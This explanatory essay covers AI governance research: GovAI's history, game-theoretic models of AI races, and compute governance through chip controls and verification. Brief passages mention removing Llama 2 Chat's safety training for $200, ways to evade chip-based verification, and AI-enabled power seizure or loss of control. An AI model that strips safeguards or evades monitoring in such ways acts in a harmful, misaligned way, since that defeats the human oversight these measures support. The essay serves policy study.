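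The team's most concrete proposal was the windfall clause, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. An AI company would promise in advance to give away a substantial share of its profits if they ever became extremely large, for example above 1% of world output. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because success on that scale is unlikely, and it may win goodwill from employees and governments. Its weak point is enforcement, because a company that rich would have both a reason to escape the promise and the means to try. The clause therefore only works if courts or governments are still strong enough to enforce it.

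### Other agendas of the time

Others had set out questions for AI policy before Dafoe, but the best-known earlier documents had different priorities from his. In September 2016 a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project based at Stanford, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel, mostly AI researchers, considered how AI might change a typical North American city in areas such as transport, health care and policing. It found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. It advised governments to hire more technical experts and warned against regulating AI as a single thing, since cars and medical devices pose different risks.

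President Obama's White House came closer to Dafoe's subject in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), which discussed superintelligence and concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. Officials thought the best way to prepare for distant risks was to work on present ones, such as privacy and security, while funding long-term research. Dafoe partly agreed, but he thought some problems, especially an international race, needed separate study. A second report, in December, dealt with automation and jobs.

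The AI Now reports were more critical of the companies. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker organised a symposium with the White House in New York in July 2016 and based their first report on it. They focused on health care, work, inequality and ethics over the next five to ten years. In the 2017 report, Crawford, Whittaker and their colleagues called on public agencies in criminal justice, health, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems that outsiders could not examine. Officials could act on that demand at once, whereas Dafoe advised researchers to pick the questions that most grabbed them and "start furiously working".

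Dafoe's agenda overlapped with AI Now's. Both covered surveillance, inequality and the protection of whistleblowers. They disagreed mainly about which problems should take priority. AI Now could point to people whom automated systems had already harmed, while Dafoe had to rely on forecasts and analogies. But AI then advanced quickly, as Dafoe had bet it would. Garfinkel recalls that the most impressive systems of 2016 were "more or less toys", and governments now have to deal with general-purpose AI that the AI100 panel did not plan for.

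### Which of Dafoe's questions lasted

Several of these questions grew into research programmes. GovAI now routinely measures and forecasts AI progress. In 2025 its researchers asked biologists and forecasters how language models might affect the risk of an epidemic, and found that the models had already passed thresholds the experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030. The questions about employment led to a programme on the economics of AI. One of its studies estimated that language models could directly affect 17% of the average US company's tasks, and 47% if companies partly built them into their other software. Dafoe had also asked whether AI could help people settle disputes and keep agreements. GovAI's work on this idea, "cooperative AI", led to a $15 million foundation.

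Some topics became far more important than Dafoe had expected. In 2018 he listed compute as one of five inputs to AI progress, alongside talent, data, insight and money, and GovAI now lists compute governance among its four main research questions. Regulation is an even clearer case. Dafoe discussed it in part of a section on public opinion, where he worried that a frightened public might demand "overly reactive" rules. He said little about what good rules for developers would contain, a subject on which GovAI now spends much of its time.

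Ideal governance received the least attention. None of the research programmes in GovAI's report for 2025 is about a constitution for global AI governance, humanity's common values, or value erosion. One likely reason is low demand, since a ministry may ask how to audit a developer but rarely asks for a plan for world order. Researchers also neglected robust totalitarianism for some years, but in 2025 Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, returned to a version of it with a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power. GovAI planned to study governments' own uses of AI, including military ones, in 2026.

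### Leaving Oxford

GovAI became independent in June 2021, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI's announcement said it left because DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford said that he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his appointment. The staff had already considered becoming a nonprofit because it would involve less administration, and most of GovAI's members already worked elsewhere. Sandberg, a longtime FHI researcher, says GovAI left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. The two accounts are compatible, but the announcement was written at the time, while Sandberg wrote after Oxford had closed FHI and acknowledged that his history was not unbiased.

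When GovAI announced the new arrangement, one reader asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions. It said at the time of its relaunch that Garfinkel was acting director, that Dafoe had an advisory role as president, and that it did not currently accept money from private companies.

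At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money, and researchers who left were not replaced. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy for the institute's closure. They had invented a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university had complaints too. Former staff told him that Bostrom neglected relations with the faculty, and one had written publicly that being uncooperative had badly hurt FHI. The philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might change the world. The Global Priorities Institute,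 a similar body, survived under the same faculty, which suggests that bureaucracy alone did not cause FHI's closure.

In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and concluded in August that he was not a racist. He told Ough that the university denied any link between the email and the closure, and cited a lack of administrative capacity instead.

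GovAI, by contrast, kept growing. It moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ended that year with 40 full-time staff and six more due to join in January 2026. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. Applications for its fellowships rose from about 250 in 2019, when the first fellowship offered five places, to 18,000 in 2025. About 60% of former fellows are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after they finish.

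GovAI's research has become more specific. In a December 2025 study, Luca Righetti estimated what would happen if AI helped more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. He calculated that if the share able to make such a virus rose by ten percentage points, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain. For 2026, GovAI planned similar studies of attacks on electricity grids and of cybercrime, and research on how developers can comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union.

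## How did researchers model a race to build advanced AI?

Dafoe warned in his agenda that developers in a race would have less time for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier expressed this worry mathematically in an FHI report, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers now call this kind of competition "race dynamics". *AI & Society* published a journal version of the report in 2016.

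### The first model

Each team has a capability, c, which represents its skill and resources. It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Once a team wins, only its own safety level affects the risk of disaster. That level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

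Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, so µ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Cutting corners rarely makes up for a lack of skill when µ is 10, but it almost entirely determines the outcome of the race when µ is 0.1.

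Armstrong and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. When µ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
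|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity increases the risk in every column. Giving capability more weight reduces it. With two teams and enmity e = 1, doubling the weight on capability, µ, to 2 lowers the risk from 67% to 33% if teams know only their own capability, and to 42% if they know everyone's.

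Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, presents a model with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. The 2013 model has an exception when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

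The modellers were surprised to find that information could strengthen the incentive to cut safety. A small cut only slightly improves the odds for a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals', but a team that knows a rival is close behind may need the cut to win. The modellers admitted that it sounds odd for a team not to know its own capability, but they thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

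### Two teams and a known lead

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e). The follower holds back as long as

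s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing its lead, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to draw level, for a payoff of 0.2, and it gets the same payoff (0.4 × 0.5) by letting the leader win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake with a level just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, while letting the leader win would give it only 0.25. Two equal teams end up with no safety, although both would be better off if they could agree to be careful.

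The 60% risk depends heavily on the assumption that each point of safety reduces speed by a full point, so it is not a forecast. If each point of safety reduced speed by only half a point, the same lead would allow safety of 0.8 and the risk would be 20%. Dafoe's question about how much developers would have to give up for safety is therefore central to how dangerous a race is. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, that teams choose once and cannot react, that no customer, court or regulator punishes recklessness, and that everyone knows the true risk. If a follower underestimated the risk of its AI, it would be more willing to overtake, and the leader would have to cut precautions further to stay ahead.

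Enmity is easier to change than the technology, and the paper suggests reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extended the model to O'Keefe's proposal that companies promise to share extreme profits. Such a promise makes losing less bad, which has the same effect in the model as lowering e. In the example above, halving e to 0.25 would double the leader's safety to 0.8.

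### Could companies agree to be careful?

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they do not usually abandon safety to do so. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts and customers make dangerous drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex system is safe, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

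The three, who all worked at OpenAI, treated the race as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that everyone be careful but has a reason to cut corners itself. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the other company does. Now suppose customers learn to recognise the safer product, so that a company cutting corners alone gets only 2. If p is the chance that the other company will be careful, being careful is worth 3p and cutting corners is worth 2p + (1 − p). Being careful is the better choice when p is above one half, so enough trust in the other company now gives each a reason to be careful, which it did not under the original payoffs.

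Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that favour cooperation. Most resemble those Dafoe had listed, such as trust and having little to gain by cheating, but they also include expecting a bad result if everyone cheats. The researchers pointed to the American nuclear industry, whose operators inspect one another through a shared institute. This scheme has a better reputation than a similar one in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator backs it.

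Their analysis applies only if being first is valuable, and they acknowledged that later entrants to a market often do better. They also treated care as a yes-or-no choice, although a company can reduce its testing by a week at a time without clearly breaking any agreement.

### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a rule against unsafe development would improve on what developers do anyway. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more. Careful developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Reckless ones move at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a setback that destroys their gains. (Here s means speed, not safety.)

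If the prize is near and large, careful development is better for the group when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but it spreads through the population only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). The second threshold is higher because a reckless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it.

If recklessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of a setback is enough to keep developers careful. Between the two, developers become reckless even though they would be better off careful, so regulation helps. Below 33%, a rule would only slow them down. If the prize is far off, developers depend more on the income they earn along the way, and careful ones often do well without a rule.

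The lower threshold depends heavily on what the modeller counts as welfare. Han and colleagues recommend risk-taking at a 30% chance of a setback because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. That measure may be reasonable when the setback is a failed product, but it would be a very poor guide if the disaster also killed people outside the industry.

### When a larger lead fails to bring safety

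Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a larger lead sometimes makes the race more dangerous, which never happens in the 2013 model with public information. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. A disaster harms both states.

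The main difference is that a state which deploys early has some chance of winning even if its rival knows more. A state slightly behind may therefore gamble on a technology it barely understands, although it could get the same performance more safely if it caught up. A close race is safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is good enough to win. When enmity is moderate or the weaker state has little hope of winning, that state prefers to wait, so a larger gap is safer. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners, who may cheat when they are a little behind but give up when they are far behind.

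They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if doing so carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Just above 17%, the weaker state can be content to wait. Reducing the risk from slightly above 17% to slightly below it would therefore make each deployment safer but a disaster more likely overall. Larger reductions still help, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states were already willing to deploy.

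The paper cautions against concluding from its results that a government should help a rival catch up or try to leave it hopelessly behind. Efforts to reduce enmity may work better, and in the model they never increase the risk. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

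### Is it dangerous to call it a race?

Enmity is a fixed number in these models, but in reality it depends partly on what people say. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict between countries more likely, even if no race is under way. They wanted researchers to look for descriptions of AI that encourage collaboration. In the 2013 model, for example, if a government comes to believe that second place means ruin, e rises from 0.5 to 1, and the leader in the earlier example can maintain a safety level of only 0.2.

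Companies also have commercial reasons to promote the idea of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, recounts a report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this pattern of officials giving up domestic rules for fear of falling behind other countries.

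Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, describing the race between the United States and China for global dominance as largely a fiction. In the same passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. Other scholars disagree about China's aims, but the danger he sees does not depend on those aims. The Transformer article warns that the story of a US-China race could create one.

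One reply is that competition exists whatever people call it, and a company that stopped using the word "race" could still lose customers to a faster rival. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's public ambition to lead in AI. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises Washington's strategy but accepts that the competition is real.

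Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that people are rushing to build AI, but argues that this does not show that rushing is in their own interest. The word "race" may therefore describe the competitors' behaviour correctly while misleading them about what they stand to gain. This is a stronger objection to the rhetoric than denying that competition exists, because it applies even if every rival is moving as fast as it can.

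### Threats between states

Some recent writers hope that the threat of sabotage will discourage a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. States can already threaten one another's AI projects, for instance with cyberattacks. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance has less reason to make one. The paper presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist, rather than as a call for attacks, and proposes ways to keep it stable.

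An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the nuclear comparison fails. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, each country has a reason to launch an unsafe system before its rival can. In the 2013 model, this incentive can be extreme. With enmity of 0.9, a government whose rival has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster expects a payoff of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from letting that rival win, so it would prefer to launch its own system with a 10% chance of avoiding disaster.

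In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that often motivate a race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also make racing self-defeating. A rival that fears for its survival has a strong reason to start a war before the project succeeds, and haste makes it more likely that nobody will control the superintelligence. Their argument supports the MAIM premise that rivals would intervene, but gives less reason to expect them to do so calmly.

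*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why moving faster hurts safety even if researchers use AI to help with safety work. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have each generation of AI for half as long before a more capable one replaces it. They can therefore expect to have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

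Direct evidence about how governments would behave is scarce. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about possible AI futures. The facilitators reported that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They were observing people play a game whose designers were already interested in such risks, so their reports are more useful for finding possible problems than for estimating how likely those problems are.

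### How companies trade speed against safety

The evidence on companies is stronger, though much of it comes from insiders. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that companies must improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

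These statements show that people in the industry feel the pressure, but not how much it has reduced safety. They also don't show whether companies will act on them. OpenAI gave up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, so a company can sometimes accept a delay while its rivals continue. But holding back one model is easier than slowing the research behind it. Anthropic, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to take part.

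In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether companies could slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means stopping to let safety research catch up.

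Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If both pace themselves to match it, profits grow by 10%. Racing adds ten percentage points of growth, so the firms do better by pacing together only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. The firms race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, and the firms may race even though both would earn more by pacing. Firms that care only about profit would therefore tolerate risks that most other people would find appalling. Fudenberg and Koh also note a different concern, raised by some critics of pacing, that government intervention could protect the leading companies from competition.

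Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product has more to gain from cheating, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, while firms in this one can watch each other and respond. Openness about capabilities is more likely to help if a company still has time to react when it sees its rival speed up.

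## How did computing power become a target for governance?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to slow down together if each can see how fast the other is moving. A data centre that uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes is harder to hide than code or ideas. Between 2018 and 2024, a small group of researchers developed this observation into compute governance, the use of AI chips to monitor and control AI.

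### From forecasting to control

Researchers first measured compute to predict AI progress. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold in total, whereas Moore's law, the trend in which chips double their number of transistors about every two years, would have produced only sevenfold growth. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) examined what would happen if training compute kept growing at the rate OpenAI reported. At constant chip prices, a $10 million experiment would become a $1 billion one in less than two years.

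Later measurements showed slower growth. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites data from the research group Epoch showing that compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and March 2023, or grew a little over fourfold a year. At that rate, compute would have grown about 2,000-fold over the period in which OpenAI found 300,000-fold growth. Even at the slower rate, compute grew much faster than chips improved, so developers had to buy more chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch estimate that 40% of the growth came from using more chips, 33% from longer training and only 27% from better chips.

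Two months before OpenAI's post, Tim Hwang, an affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, had suggested that compute could also be used to govern AI. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that most writers mentioned computers only as the reason AI had improved. He pointed out that hardware production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor, and less able to evade regulation, which makes it a "tangible point of control". He expected governments to use export controls, support for domestic chipmakers and hardware standards. But he warned that this control might not last, because new methods could reduce the need for compute, and scarce chips would give researchers a reason to look for them.

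### The chokepoints

*AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Washington think tank CSET, identified hardware as a place where governments could control AI, partly because they can't effectively control general-purpose AI software, algorithms or datasets. Developers also can't easily make do with older AI chips, because developing leading systems on them takes at least ten times as much money and time.

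*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) described how companies make a chip. Engineers first use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. A factory, or "fab", then coats a disc of silicon with light-sensitive material, shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit, and etches the pattern into the layer below. The fab repeats these steps for dozens of layers, and then another plant cuts up the disc and tests and packages the chips. The most advanced form of the printing step, called lithography, uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

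One chip may need more than 1,000 steps and cross borders 70 times. Khan and colleagues estimated that companies from the United States and allied countries and regions added 92% of the value and Chinese companies 6%. They called an item a chokepoint if advanced chip production requires it and only the United States and its allies make it. The concentration is extreme at several steps, according to Khan and colleagues for design software and Sastry and colleagues for the rest:

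| Step | Dominant supplier | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | US companies | 96% |
| Design of graphics chips for data centres | Nvidia (US) | Over 90% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, 2020 | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on TSMC to make them, and TSMC relies on ASML's machines, which cost more than $100 million each. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography as the main chokepoint for China. He thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, because the existing suppliers had too great an advantage and China lacked skilled workers.

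Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, recommended denying China the machines and materials for making advanced chips while letting it buy finished chips for peaceful commercial uses. China would remain dependent on imports, and the United States and its allies could refuse chips for purposes such as nuclear weapons design or mass surveillance. A broad ban on chip sales would deprive the Western industry of much of its income, because Chinese companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion their government spent on subsidies.

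Khan's brief also contained an early proposal for using a trade policy aimed at China to govern AI. Exporters would report who bought AI chips and how many, and governments could enforce safety rules by stopping chip sales to developers whose unsafe work might start a race to the bottom.

### The case for compute, premise by premise

Sastry and 18 colleagues, from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities, made the fullest case for governing AI through computing power, or compute. They start from the premise that compute strongly influences what the most advanced models can do. Their main evidence is scaling laws, which show that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). These laws are less reliable for predicting particular abilities, which may appear suddenly.

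The next premise is that people can detect large computing clusters. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. The cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can usually find a data center that large, but they can't tell whether its machines are training a model or serving web pages, and a determined government might build one underground.

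Compute is excludable too, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold once someone has published them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no good measure of researchers' talent. Finally, the supply of compute is concentrated, so a government has only a few companies to regulate.

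If these premises hold, governments can use compute to see who is able to train advanced models, for instance by requiring cloud companies to identify large customers. They can also allocate computing power, as the United States and Britain do when they fund machines for academic researchers, and enforce rules by withholding chips or cloud access from violators. More speculative proposals include chips that stop working when a licence expires, and chips that start a large training run only after several parties approve it.

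Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these policies, if any, were desirable. A hacker could exploit a remote off switch, and a government that controlled compute could use it to entrench its power. They therefore wanted rules to exclude consumer devices and other small-scale computing. By their estimate, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022.

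Most product regulation deals with sale and use, so the authors also had to explain why governments should intervene during training. They argued that a regulator may never find the few chips running a stolen copy of a model, but training a new frontier model takes far more hardware, which a government is more likely to notice in time.

### Checking what a chip has computed

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, Shavit (2023) designed a way to check what chips had been used for, which counting them can't show. The method was meant to let governments verify that a company or a rival state had not trained a forbidden model, without making developers disclose their data or code.

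In his scheme, software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a recorded run. The two sides then check securely that repeating the recorded training would produce those weights. Governments also track chip sales, so that nobody can secretly stockpile chips.

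Random inspection works well against large runs. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips and leaves a fingerprint on each of them. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding it. If the run used only ten chips, they would have about a 3% chance.

Shavit acknowledged that his design depended on unsolved technical problems, including how to prove that a training record is genuine when a state's hackers may have forged it. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Even so, his design is the kind of method Baker hoped countries would develop before they needed it.

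### A threshold, worked through

A compute threshold is much simpler to apply, because a developer can estimate the training compute before it starts. For a standard language model, the usual formula is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

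6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of this model would have to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would not have required the developer to report the model, because the order's general threshold was 10²⁶ operations. A model of the same size would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

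A hobbyist could not come close to either threshold. At the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues assumed, training the model in this example would take 20,000 H100s about 70 days and cost about $190 million. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model might help someone design a biological weapon.

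President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU threshold remains, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues advised regulators to review such thresholds at least once a year. They regarded training compute as a rough proxy for capability that could help regulators decide which models to examine more closely but could not replace testing.

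### What the chip controls say

The US Commerce Department had already restricted China's access to compute. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. These included Nvidia's leading A100 and H100. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, the rules also required licences to export certain advanced manufacturing equipment to chipmakers in China and Macau. Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some restrictions applied to chips made abroad with American technology.

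The controls went further than Khan had advised, because they denied China many finished chips as well as the means to make them. Some critics shared his view that keeping China reliant on foreign suppliers would have been wiser.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections, and in October 2023 the department rewrote the limits to cover them. It also extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the lithography machines, had announced their own equipment controls in May and June of that year, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*.

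American policy has since changed direction more than once. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration introduced a rule establishing worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements in the rule. The Department of Commerce still requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

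In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. An outside laboratory must test every shipment, and the exporter must list remote users in China and several other countries. The exported chips may provide no more than half as much computing power as those shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

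The original controls of October 2022 also left a gap in cloud computing. Khan had warned in 2021 that a Chinese buyer could set up a shell company and rent restricted chips through the cloud. The Congressional Research Service noted that the rules placed no controls on Chinese AI companies that used cloud services, inside or outside China, to train their models.

### Will chips remain a useful target?

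Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. On that trend, an ability that first requires 10²⁶ operations would require 10²⁵ about four and a half years later. Efficiency improved faster on some tasks. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that, after three years, a new design matched an earlier translation system using 61 times less compute. At that pace, the same tenfold reduction would take about 20 months.

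Chips also become cheaper. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years and algorithms improve at the AlexNet rate, the cost of training a model of a given ability more than halves each year. The $190 million model in the earlier example would cost less than $2 million to train after about six years, and far more people could afford to build it.

Sastry and colleagues accept this trend but argue that the leading developers benefit from it too. They can combine better algorithms with more compute, so the most capable models should still come from a few large companies. Society could also use these models to prepare defences before others catch up. This argument is strong if the danger comes from being ahead, as with a military advantage, but weaker if an ability is dangerous in anyone's hands. A model that can help design an epidemic virus is still dangerous when better models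 exist, so the risk depends heavily on whether the defences are ready in time.

Some risks never required much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, with $200 and a single chip. Sastry and colleagues concede that such cases need other policies.

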